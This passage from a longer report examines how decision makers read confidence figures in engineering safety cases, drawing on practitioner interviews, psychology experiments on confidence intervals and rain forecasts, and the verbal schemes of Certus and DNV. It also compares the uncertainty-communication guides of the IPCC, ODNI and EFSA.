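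The rule can also affect which weakness to fix first. Suppose a team can raise one of those three ratings by 0.05. If the confidences are multiplied, raising the weakest subclaim increases the combined figure most. If the doubts are multiplied, raising the strongest does, and if the ratings are averaged, all three give the same increase. The warning about Jane Green depends less on such choices because she approved so much of the evidence. The team can act on it by having someone else check her reviews. Hobbs and colleagues still want to try the technique on a larger, real safety case, and they point out that a careless reviewer could defeat the timing check by waiting a few days before approving an unread report.

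## How do readers understand such figures?

Finding out how often decision makers misread a confidence figure requires studying readers, because it can't be calculated. Safety practitioners have described in interviews what they find difficult about such figures, and psychologists have tested how people read similar numbers in research reports and weather forecasts. The interviews record only practitioners' opinions. The experiments measure actual mistakes, but they didn't test safety practitioners or use figures from safety cases.

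### What practitioners report

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or other assurance cases for real systems. They invited 29 people from their own professional networks, of whom 25 were interested and 21 met the entry criteria. The participants had an average of 16 years' experience in system assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases in the car industry and six in defence, and 13 were based in North America. Sixteen had reviewed cases and 14 had written them, but only five had approved one. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of people who write and review safety cases rather than those who approve them.

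One interviewer asked everyone the same questions by video call and followed up on interesting answers. Two analysts then read the transcripts separately and labelled each passage with one to three topics, adding new topics to a shared list as they came up. They agreed on 57 percent of the detailed labels at first, and on 97 percent after discussing their differences. A topic counted for a participant if both analysts assigned it to at least one passage, so the totals measure how many people raised a topic but not how strongly they felt about it.

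The participants preferred methods without numbers. All 19 had used some form of review, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, often based on standards. One recalled that when the team first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases for the same product had missed. Only two participants had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods, but 12 of them had never used one on a real system, and the other's experience was unclear. The only participant with a positive opinion had used one on a real system, and had found it useful to show experts a provisional figure and let them correct it.

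When the interviewer asked what stops people from assessing confidence, 13 participants mentioned the extra work, 12 a lack of usable guidance, and 10 difficulty in interpreting quantitative results. Diemert and colleagues illustrate this last difficulty with their own example, a figure of 0.82. They ask whether it is high, whether it is enough to put the system into use, and, if not, whether 0.87 would be enough after more work.

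Nine participants raised subjectivity as a concern. One pointed out that two people could enter totally different numbers, "and then who do we trust?" Nine also asked how anyone could come to trust the assessment method's result. This concern also applied to methods without numbers, since people who look for defeaters don't know when they have looked long enough.

Another participant imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86 percent confident the system wouldn't harm anyone, and expected the regulator to ask for proof. Taken literally, that statement is about whether harm will occur, so the remaining 14 percent would be the chance of harm. The remark shows how easily a speaker can turn a claim about a failure probability into a claim that no harm will occur, though it was casual and not a test of understanding.

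People outside the assessment team often see the results. Fourteen participants had used confidence assessments of some kind to communicate with managers and others with an interest in the system, and six had used them to support a decision to deploy it. Some worried that readers would put too much trust in an unreliable number because numbers work well elsewhere in engineering. Without a number, those readers would have to judge the case another way.

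The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so the proportion who mentioned difficulty interpreting the figures, ten out of 19, may not hold for practitioners in general. The questions were also open-ended, and someone who didn't mention interpretation might have agreed it was a problem if asked directly. Diemert and colleagues describe their findings as a theory for later studies to test.

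The study also recorded barriers but did not test how anyone read a figure. Someone who confidently mistakes 0.93 for a success rate would not report any difficulty, so the number who would misread a figure could be well above ten. Diemert and colleagues compare their results with five earlier studies, which had 133 participants in all. Those studies used interviews and questionnaires to ask how people prepare and use assurance cases, but did not test how well anyone understood a confidence figure. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled experiments to check, among other things, whether assessment methods are understandable.

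### Misread confidence intervals

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range that a researcher calculates from data, using a procedure that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. The percentage describes the procedure. The same is true when a team tests a reactor protection system to a 93 percent confidence level.

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested whether psychology students and researchers understand confidence intervals. They surveyed 442 first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students who had, and 120 researchers, two of whom they later excluded. Participants read about a professor who reports a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, then marked six statements as true or false. They knew that all, several or none might be correct. Hoekstra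 and colleagues considered all six false.

On average, the first-year students accepted 3.51 of the six statements, the master's students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. Fifty-nine percent of the researchers accepted the statement that there is a 95 percent probability that the true average lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Only three researchers rejected all six. People who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

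Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would accept three of the six statements on average and reject all six about once in 64 attempts, so the researchers' average score was slightly worse than chance. But a score close to chance can reflect either a definite wrong belief or guessing. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) argued in *The Interpretation of Scholars’ Interpretations of Confidence Intervals* that the survey could not distinguish the two, because it contained no correct statements and no "don't know" option.

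García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana repeated the study in Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students, and added two statements that they considered correct. The first-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements equally often, which suggests they were guessing. The master's students were somewhat more likely to accept the correct ones. Of the 144 master's students who answered a further question about which statements they would have preferred to skip, 18 would have skipped all eight and only 15 would have skipped none.

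This is good evidence that the original survey made some people look mistaken when they didn't know the answer. The evidence that the better-informed students understood confidence intervals is weaker. When García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana left out the answers that students would have skipped, acceptance rose for all eight statements, and the two correct ones did not stand out. They attribute this to ambiguity in some of the original six, which a knowledgeable student could read as true. Guessing also can't fully explain the wrong answers to this kind of question. Hoekstra and colleagues describe an older survey by Oakes, in which academic psychologists judged statements about significance tests. Even with the correct interpretation on the list, the psychologists accepted about two false statements on average, and only about 11 percent accepted the correct one.

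The experts also disagree about which statements are correct. One of the two statements that García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana added is that anyone who puts the true average between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 0.95 probability of being right. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues had already argued against such readings in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015), replying to a similar objection by Miller and Ulrich. In their example, ten measurements give an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and a reliable source then reveals the true spread of such measurements. The spread in the sample is 1.4 times as large. Intervals from samples with this ratio contain the true average 99.8 percent of the time. The percentage for the same interval is therefore 95 or 99.8, depending on which other samples it is grouped with, so neither can simply be the probability that this interval contains the true average.

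Safety cases give a practical reason to side with Morey and colleagues. When most of the systems tested are bad, as in the earlier example of 1,000 systems, a regulator will be badly wrong if they treat the confidence level as the probability that a passing system satisfies the claim.

*Beyond psychology* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports a later survey of 1,479 researchers and students from many fields, including engineering, recruited through online advertisements in China. It found that 93 percent made at least one mistake about confidence intervals, but the survey asked about four statements, all of them false, so random guessing would produce at least one mistake 94 percent of the time. The answers to single statements are more informative. Just over half of the 151 respondents from engineering and agronomy accepted the false statement that the true value lies in the interval with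 95 percent probability, compared with a third of the 203 from mathematics and statistics. Specialist training seems to help, though a third is still a large share.

Lyu and colleagues also asked respondents to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The average rating was above 3.8 for every statement, and most respondents were confident even in their wrong answers. If decision makers are similar, those who misread a figure may see no reason to ask the assessors what it means.

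The mistake in these surveys applies directly to the classical confidence level of a test, but readers are right to take the assessors' subjective probability as the probability that the claim is true. Someone who learned in a statistics course never to read confidence as a probability could therefore misunderstand a figure from Bloomfield and Rushby's method. The surveys can't show how many people would mistake the remaining 0.07 for a chance of failure, because none of the survey statements expresses a similar mistake.

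Hoekstra and colleagues asked participants to answer without consulting anything. A regulator is usually better placed, because they can question the assessors and call in a statistician. But Hoekstra and colleagues also cite a study in which statisticians at pharmaceutical companies misinterpreted significance tests.

### A 30 percent chance of rain

Research on weather forecasts is closer to the misreading of 0.07, because it concerns what a percentage is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. They asked which of three statements best explained the forecast in the title: that it will rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow (which is what meteorologists mean), for 30 percent of the time tomorrow, or in 30 percent of the region.

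About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct meaning of a 30 percent chance of rain, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. Europeans most often thought the forecast meant that it would rain for 30 percent of the time, and in every European city the correct answer was the one most people considered least appropriate. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

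The mass media in New York had reported such forecasts since 1965, longer than in any of the other cities. But Amsterdam's had reported them since 1975, and people there did not do clearly better than people in Athens, where the mass media didn't report them at all. People who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to answer correctly. In *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig later put a similar question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany, and most still misinterpreted the forecast. The same people greatly underestimated the uncertainty of forecasts that gave no probability. Leaving the number out of a safety case might likewise make its claim look more certain than it is.

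Gigerenzer and colleagues blame misunderstandings of percentages on a missing reference class, the group of cases that the figure refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five out of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

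This is an anecdote, but the error is almost the same as reading 0.07 doubt as a 7 percent failure rate. The patients took a percentage of people for a percentage of occasions in one person's life. Similarly, a reader of the reactor safety case can mistake doubt about what kind of system the plant has for the percentage of demands on which that system will fail. In both cases, people assume the figure refers to the class most relevant to them, which for a plant manager is the demands on the plant's own system.

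The pedestrians read only one sentence, whereas a regulator normally reads the full claim next to the figure. An executive who sees just "confidence: 0.93" on a summary slide has about as little context as the pedestrians did. Professional knowledge may not prevent the confusion either, as a scientist at the Dutch weather institute told Gigerenzer and colleagues that meteorologists shared it.

Confidence figures are harder to explain than forecasts in one respect, because assessors lack a forecaster's track record. If an assessor's 0.93 is a subjective probability, explaining it as "93 out of 100 cases like this one" would suggest that the assessor has such a record.

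### Using a number without being able to define it

People can sometimes act sensibly on a number they can't explain. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour-long errand. The average answer was 55.9 percent among those who understood the forecast correctly, 53.5 percent among those who thought the percentage meant how much of the time it would rain, and 50.6 percent among those who thought it meant how much of the region would get rain. The three groups would usually have made the same decision despite their incompatible explanations. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* cites recent research suggesting that non-experts can use probabilities in weather forecasts effectively.

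It would be risky to expect readers to handle confidence figures as well as they handle weather forecasts. Most people have acted on rain forecasts and seen what happened, so they have some idea of how to use a 50 percent chance of rain. Someone approving a reactor protection system seldom finds out whether the claimed failure probability was right. Misreading the figure could also have more serious consequences. It hardly matters to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella if 30 percent refers to days or hours, but whether 0.07 refers to the claim or to the demands on the system could decide whether the plant opens.

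Without that experience, a reader has little to compare a figure with. In the example of 0.82 and 0.87, a reader who sees both figures, produced by the same method for the same claim, can tell that 0.87 is better and that the doubt has fallen by more than a quarter. A reader who sees only 0.82 may borrow a scale from exam marks, for example, where 82 percent is a good result. Even seeing both figures doesn't show whether either is high enough. Under the break-even rule, 0.87 is enough and 0.82 is too low only if the loss from relying on a false claim is between about 4.6 and 6.7 times the benefit of relying on a true one.

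Researchers could test this by giving engineers, executives and regulators the same short safety case, with the gains and losses spelled out, and asking whether they would approve the system. One group would see a confidence of 0.82, another would see 0.87, and a third would see both. If the first two groups approved equally often while the third clearly preferred 0.87, that would suggest people can rank such figures but can't judge one alone. The researchers could also ask for the chance that the system fails on its next demand. To avoid the problem with the confidence interval survey, the answers should include "can't tell from this figure", which is correct if the case doesn't include how badly the system might miss its target.

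## Would words or plain verdicts be read better?

A reader has to subtract a confidence of 0.93 from 1 to get the 0.07 chance of failure. If the assessors had reported "very high" confidence, the reader would have nothing to subtract. Two recent proposals therefore drop the number from the result. Certus reports a term such as "high", and a method from the Norwegian company DNV reports only that a claim is true, false or uncertain.

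Words may also suit the assessors better. Diemert expects that two experts who can't agree whether their belief is 0.62 or 0.71 might readily agree to call it "moderate". He also worries that people who pass a figure on can easily repeat the number without the careful explanation that came with it.

### How Certus combines words

An assessor using Certus chooses a term for each piece of evidence at the bottom of the argument. Each term stands for a fuzzy set of values between 0 and 1. In an illustration in their 2025 paper, Diemert and Weber count values from 0.6 to 0.8 as fully "high". Membership falls to zero at 0.5 and 0.9, so 0.85 is about half in the set. The reactor's 0.93 lies outside the set, so a decision maker who translated it as "high" would understate it.

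The assessors also write a rule for each argument step, in a notation close to English. A rule might set confidence in a claim equal to confidence in the evidence, up to a maximum of "high". For steps where several items contribute equally, Certus has a ready-made rule called FUSE. It numbers the seven terms from 0 to 6 (zero, very low, low, medium, high, very high, certain), averages the numbers, and rounds down. "Medium" (3) and "very low" (1) average 2, which is "low". "Very high" (5) and "low" (2) average 3.5, which rounds down to "medium". Defeaters count as negative scores.

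Certus can expand FUSE into a list of every combination and its result, so a reader can check the rule without knowing fuzzy set theory. But the rule still relies on arithmetic that treats the step from "very low" to "low" as equal to the step from "very high" to "certain", and nobody has shown that assessors use the words that way.

### What the dissertation changed

Diemert's 2026 dissertation uses two measures to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. Possibility is how far the evidence allows the claim to be true, and necessity is how far the evidence supports it. If the evidence rules the claim out, possibility is 0. If there is no evidence either way, possibility is 1 and necessity is 0. If the claim is certainly true, both are 1. Diemert joins the two measures end to end and relabels the result as a belief scale from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (uncertain)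 to +1 (certainly true).

There are now nine main terms: reject, very opposed, opposed, skeptical, uncertain, low, high, very high and certain. On the new scale, "high" fully covers 0.5 to 0.8, and "very high" fully covers 0.8 and above. In the simplest conversion, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, so the reactor's 0.93 becomes 0.86. That is fully "very high" and partly "high", whereas the 2025 illustration put 0.93 entirely outside "high". A reader would need to know which version the assessors used.

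The new scale still leaves some ambiguity. If a claim has certain support and an equally certain defeater, FUSE returns "uncertain", the same term it gives a claim with no evidence. A decision maker might want to respond differently to those two cases.

The dissertation adds a method for using the language, in which the organisation sets its deployment criteria before anyone rates the evidence or the defeaters. Diemert gives no universal minimum, but suggests requiring "high" or "very high". He advises against requiring "certain" because experts would then have little room to express doubt.

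His running example concerns a car's adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. The top claim is that it doesn't make the car less safe while it is switched off, and the criterion is a belief of at least "very high". The assessment goes as follows:

- An analysis of how a hardware interlock could fail is rated "certain", but one analysis can't fully establish that the interlock works, so the rule limits that claim to "high".
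- An inspection of the software is rated "very high", and the rule limits the claim it supports to "low".
- FUSE combines "high" and "low" into "low" for the subclaim that the cruise control won't brake or change engine power while off.
- A second subclaim says that it has no other way of affecting the car. This has no supporting evidence, and a defeater suggests that it might interfere with other electronics. The assessor is "skeptical" of the defeater, which leaves the subclaim "uncertain".
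- The last rule uses the first subclaim's value if the second is at least "high", and otherwise the lower of the two. The result is "uncertain", so the system fails the criterion.

A manager could see from this reasoning that the missing evidence about other electronics lowers the result. The rating of the defeater also depends on reports from cars in use. More than ten suspected cases of interference in a month would lower belief in the top claim to "very opposed".

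The limits are still judgements, though. In the 2025 version of the same example, Diemert and Weber let software inspection support a claim up to "high", and the dissertation lowers that limit to "low". Restoring the old limit would raise the first subclaim from "low" to "high", but the final result would still be "uncertain".

### Has anyone tested how people read the terms?

Diemert compared Certus with two numerical methods on how results move through larger arguments, how much work users have to do, how strongly results respond to changed ratings and what kinds of reasoning the rules can express. When five items were each rated 0.9, one numerical rule gave a result of 0.59, while the ready-made rules in Certus kept the result at "very high". He counts this stability as an advantage. But if the items are independent and all five have to be true, 0.59 is the correct probability and "very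 high" overstates the confidence.

He also applied Certus to part of a safety case for gVent, a prototype medical device. The device and its original safety argument were real, but Diemert invented some of the evidence and all of the field reports. The assessment took about four hours and 144 decisions, and belief in the top claim was "high", enough to meet the criterion. In his scenario, hospitals then reported memory errors, belief fell to "skeptical", and the developers told clinicians to suspend use or restart the device every 24 hours. Diemert did the whole assessment himself and acknowledges that confirmation bias may have affected it.

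No decision makers took part in any of this work. Diemert lists 24 requirements for a good method and considers 19 fully satisfied. Ease of interpretation is one of four that he considers satisfied only "in principle", because he has not tested it with users. So the idea that people read "very high" more accurately than 0.93 is still a hypothesis.

### True, false or uncertain

The DNV method doesn't use degrees of confidence. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, call a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict. Knowledge is strong if it passes four tests. The evidence must point consistently in one direction, after a search for counter-evidence. Its interpretation must be uncontroversial. The evidence must also come from a trusted source without conflicts of interest, or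 have been independently verified. The methods behind it must be recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts must have approved them.

If the knowledge is weaker, assessors may still assume the claim is true or false, as long as someone can enforce the assumption or detect when it stops holding. Otherwise, the claim is uncertain.

In one example, the top claim is that a machine-learning tool finds cracks in a structure as well as an expert who inspects it close up. The direct evidence is a test in which the tool and the experts found cracks at similar rates in the same images. Hafver and colleagues treat that subclaim as true. But the step from it to the top claim also needs a justification, which is that experts perform about as well looking at images as they do inspecting the real structure. Nobody has settled whether experts find more cracks in person, so the justification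 and the top claim are both uncertain, however good the image test was.

This rule for justifications is the method's main innovation. It differs from simply requiring both the subclaim and the justification to be true:

| Subclaim | Justification | If both must be true | Rule of Hafver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| True | False | False | Uncertain |
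| False | True | False | False |
| False | Uncertain | False | Uncertain |
| False | False | False | Uncertain |

The third row supports the new rule. If experts do find more cracks in person than in images, the image test can't show that the tool matches their in-person performance, but the tool might still match it.

Hafver and colleagues refuse to use probabilities because a number doesn't show how much knowledge went into it, and that information is lost as the numbers move up the argument. They do show how a probabilistic version of their rule would look. If *A* is the subclaim, *B* the justification and *C* the conclusion, and 0.5 stands for complete ignorance, then

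P(*C*) = P(*A*)P(*B*) + 0.5(1 − P(*B*)).

With confidence of 0.95 in the subclaim and 0.9 in the justification, the formula gives 0.905 for the conclusion. They advise against using it, even to find out which uncertainties matter most, because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

The verdicts that Hafver and colleagues propose are simple to read but leave out a lot. They say that any remaining uncertainty makes the top claim uncertain, and that nobody should accept an argument in that state. A case with one small gap therefore gets the same verdict as a case with almost no evidence. A verdict of "true" leaves out the chance that strong knowledge is wrong. In the earlier reactor example, 88 percent of the chance of failure came from the possibility that the claim was false, and a decision maker who heard only "true" would probably ignore that part. Hafver and colleagues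 have not yet tested the method on real cases.

### What "a fair chance" meant

The main objection to words is that people read them differently. In early 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The landing at the Bay of Pigs that April was a disaster.

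*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently people understood the phrase. David Gray, the officer who wrote it, later said that it was a warning, like a "fair" grade of C on a test, and that the Joint Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps, one of the Joint Chiefs, said afterwards that the plan should have worked. Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefings, and President Kennedy came to believe that the military had endorsed the plan.

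These recollections date from after the failure, when everyone involved had reason to remember their own view favourably. But an informal poll some 60 years later, at a workshop held by the forecasting company Good Judgment, suggests that the confusion was real. According to *vague verbiage in forecasting*, participants who turned the wording into a percentage gave answers from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60, twice the 30 percent that Gray remembered. The poll was not a controlled experiment, and "fair" is unusually ambiguous because it can mean "quite good" or "mediocre". Answers for "very high" would probably vary less.

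Unlike the Joint Chiefs, Certus also defines its terms. This helps the assessors, who work with the definitions in front of them. An executive who sees "high" on a summary slide will probably rely on the everyday meaning, and may not know a definition exists. The poll's spread of 60 percentage points is wider than the range of "high" in the 2025 illustration, which covers 40 points even with its faded edges. Pairing each word with a number might reduce the problem.

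Even with perfect definitions, somebody has to choose the threshold for acceptance. On the dissertation's scale, a belief of 0.75 is fully "high" and half "very high", so if the criterion is "very high", the decision could depend on which word the assessor picks. The fuzzy edges don't help, because the system either goes into use or it doesn't. Certus itself reduces each fuzzy set to one number to decide which of two terms is greater, and for the 2025 illustration of "high" that number is 0.7. Someone must still explain why one word is enough and the word below it is not, just as they would for 0.93 and 0.92. Because words offer fewer possible thresholds, moving from one to the next is a larger change in confidence.

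Words are also harder to use in a calculation. Suppose "very high" means a probability between 0.9 and 1, and the reactor's protection system would fail on 1 demand in 100 if it missed its target. The chance of failure on a demand could then be between 0.0001 and 0.00109, an elevenfold range. A stated probability of 0.93 gives a single value, 0.000793.

Replacing "a fair chance" with "30 percent" would have corrected a misunderstanding, but that was only one of several problems, and the Bay of Pigs invasion might still have gone ahead. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the podcast *Stats + Stories* that he chose the invasion as an example of failure caused by using words instead of numbers. But Friedman notes that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled understanding that the Joint Chiefs thought success unlikely, and that he supported the plan anyway as the best opportunity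 the United States would get to remove Castro. The memorandum also stated outright that success would depend on a sizeable uprising or substantial reinforcements.

Numbers can leave decision makers confused too. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that in the 1970s the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency asked why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. When President Obama asked in 2011 how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, his advisers gave percentages ranging from 30 or 40 to 95. Obama reportedly said the discussion had provided "not more certainty but more confusion". But the numbers made the disagreement visible. If the advisers who said 60 and 95 percent had both said "probably", Obama might have thought they agreed.

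### When a number overrides a doubt

The case against numbers is stronger when people rely on a figure instead of what engineers know. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers were seriously concerned that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets would lose their resilience in cold weather. In Bloomfield and Rushby's brief account, managers relied instead on risk estimates that were unjustifiably precise and made too little allowance for unknowns.

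They compare this with the Bay of Pigs and conclude that numbers can suppress judgement when people use them carelessly and sharpen it when people use them well. But the two failures were of different kinds. Before the Bay of Pigs, officials disagreed about what an assessment meant. The risk estimate for the Challenger launch didn't reflect the engineers' concern, so relying on it would have been wrong even if everyone had understood it perfectly.

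Putting the estimate into words would have done little about that, because managers could have set the same concern aside by pointing to a "very low" risk. A rule like that of Hafver and colleagues addresses the problem more directly. Under such a rule, an unresolved doubt about the seals would have left the claim that the shuttle was safe to launch uncertain, however much favourable evidence there was elsewhere. Certus has a similar strict setting, in which any defeater that the assessors haven't completely rejected defeats the claim above it.

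Plain verdicts therefore seem most useful before anyone calculates a figure, so that a good average can't hide an open objection. They are much less useful for deciding whether the remaining doubt is small enough, which depends on how much there is and how serious a mistake would be. A number is still better than a word for that decision, provided the decision maker can see the engineers' objections next to it.

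## What should an interpretation guide say?

Diemert and Weber want numerical methods either to present results in a form that is hard to misread or to come with an interpretation guide that explains what the figure means and how to use it. Certus does the first by reporting results in words. Diemert and Weber's 2025 paper doesn't include a guide, but climate scientists, intelligence analysts and food safety experts have had similar trouble with their own numbers, and each group has written rules for explaining them.

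### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the panel's authors one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and no numbers. Confidence reflects the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree. The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

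Safety cases and the IPCC use "confidence" differently. The reactor's 0.93 is the probability that the failure probability lies between 0 and 0.0001. The IPCC would call this a likelihood, because its likelihood scale covers statements that an unknown quantity lies within a range. An official used to climate reports could easily take "0.93 confidence" as a grade for the evidence.

IPCC authors normally give a probability only when their confidence in it is "high" or "very high", and they can then leave the confidence unstated. Someone who reads "very likely" can therefore assume that there is good evidence behind it. Authors also must not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know, which removes the ambiguity of a bare 0.5. Under these rules, if the reactor's assessors knew very little about the test oracle, they would describe the evidence and give no figure.

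Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that team members write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. A safety case could report those first estimates. A figure of 0.93 is more reassuring if the assessors started between 0.91 and 0.95 than if they started between 0.6 and 0.99.

Even IPCC authors have had difficulty keeping the two scales apart. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the rules inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinction between the scales remains unclear.

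### The American intelligence standard

American intelligence agencies make a similar distinction. According to a National Intelligence University paper, several intelligence estimates, including the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, used confidence language without explaining it. After the 11 September 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty.

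The resulting rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies. Under these rules, likelihood concerns an event or development, and confidence concerns the basis for the analyst's judgement. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so they can't write "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

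The usual statement about the reactor also combines two numbers, 0.93 confidence and a failure probability of 0.0001. The 0.93 means nothing without the claim, so the two need to stay together, but they can go in consecutive sentences. The first would give the claim that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and the second would give the probability that this claim is true, 0.93.

ODNI also requires analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would change the judgement. For the reactor, one example would be finding that the test oracle had missed a failure.

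### EFSA's rules for a number about a number

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) often has to give a probability for a frequency, as the reactor statement does. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) contains its rules for doing this. In one example, a panel is 90 percent certain that a virus will affect at most 3 in 10,000 sheep. Experts' certainty is always given as a percentage and the outcome as a frequency, so readers are less likely to mix them up. Hart and colleagues prefer "certain" to "confident" because "confidence" has a technical meaning in statistics.

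In this form, the reactor statement becomes "the assessors are 93 percent certain that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000".

Several of EFSA's other rules deal with mistakes that a reader of a safety case could also make:

- The text should make clear that the percentage is the experts' joint judgement, not the share of experts who agree. Some people make this mistake with rain forecasts.
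- If the text mentions particular uncertainties, it should add that the experts have already allowed for them. Otherwise a reader may subtract them from the figure a second time.
- Where assessors give the probability of exceeding a safe dose, they should consider also giving the probability of exceeding it by a factor of two or five. For the reactor, they could add their certainty about a limit of 1 in 1,000, so that the reader has some idea of how badly the system might miss its target.

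EFSA writes in layers for its different audiences. A news story might begin with the conclusion and how certain it is, then give the main reasons for doubt and link to the full assessment. A safety case layered in the same way could be used by both an executive and a safety engineer.

All three organisations also define words for ranges of probability.

| Term | IPCC | ODNI | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
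| Virtually or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% (optional) | Not used | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% (optional) | Not used | 1–5% |
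| Exceptionally unlikely, almost no chance or almost impossible | 0–1% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The reactor's 0.93 is "very likely" on every scale, but 0.85 is "very likely" only on the ODNI scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a "likely" outcome could have a probability of 99 percent. A company that uses these words has to say which scale it is using.

None of the scales suits the strongest safety claims. EFSA's top term covers both a doubt of 1 in 100 and a doubt of 1 in a million, which can imply very different worst cases.

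### Do readers use a scale when they have one?

Hart and colleagues reviewed experiments by Budescu and colleagues on how people interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms. Participants often gave numbers that differed from those in the IPCC's table. They underestimated the high probabilities, overestimated the low ones, and sometimes put the terms in the wrong order. Giving them the table helped only slightly. Their answers were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the numbers appeared next to the words.

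The order of the word and the number also matters. Jenkins and colleagues, also in EFSA's review, compared four versions of the same forecast: "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first or stood alone, people tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant "never". When the number stood alone, most answers were below the correct one. When the number came before the word, answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one, so EFSA puts the number first.

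These experiments tested words with a numerical meaning, whereas a reader of the safety case has a number and needs to know what it refers to. Even so, the result about the table suggests that explaining 0.93 in an appendix may not be enough. The explanation should be in the same sentence as the figure wherever the figure appears, including on a summary slide.

There is less evidence for the form of statement that EFSA recommends. In 2019, Hart and colleagues found no study of how people understand a range of probabilities for an outcome together with a separate probability for the experts' certainty. But they found a study by Løhre and Teigen that suggests a possible difficulty. Some people correctly reason that a wide range is more likely to contain the true value, while others associate a wide range with uncertainty and a narrow one with knowledge. Someone in the second group might think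 that "at most 1 in 10,000" is more certain than "at most 1 in 1,000", although it can't be.

### Adding "good" or "bad" to the number

A reader may know what 0.93 means but not whether it is high enough. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2009), in *Bringing meaning to numbers*, tested one remedy in four experiments on health decisions. They showed adults graphs of numerical information, such as quality-of-care ratings, and in some versions added boundary lines and labels that placed the numbers on a scale from bad to good.

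With the lines and labels, people made more use of the quality ratings, and less numerate people relied less on feelings irrelevant to the decision. However, people didn't seem to process the numbers more deeply, and they remembered cost information less well. Peters and colleagues found from reaction times that people's feelings came to mind more readily than their thoughts when the labels were present, so the labels may have worked partly by giving people a feeling about each number.

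That is helpful only if the label is right. The confidence needed varies between decisions, so the boundary line in a safety case should be the threshold the decision maker set beforehand, not a mark on a general scale.

Labels don't always make a difference. *"R" you getting this?* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 1,150 people on the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each infected person infects. Adding an evaluative label had no detectable effect on how people felt about the number or how clear they found it. More numerate people found it clearer with or without the label. The experiment measured opinions about the number, whereas Peters and colleagues studied judgements and choices, so a label might still have changed what people decided.

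### A diagram, a statement and a trial

Barrett and colleagues have made the most detailed proposals for presenting confidence in a safety case to executives. They recommend a diagram that shows at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of expert agreement and the confidence figure. Expert agreement counts as high only if people with different incentives, such as outside regulators, have reviewed the case thoroughly. A short text would explain the diagram and define terms such as "unacceptable risk" by giving a probability and a size of loss.

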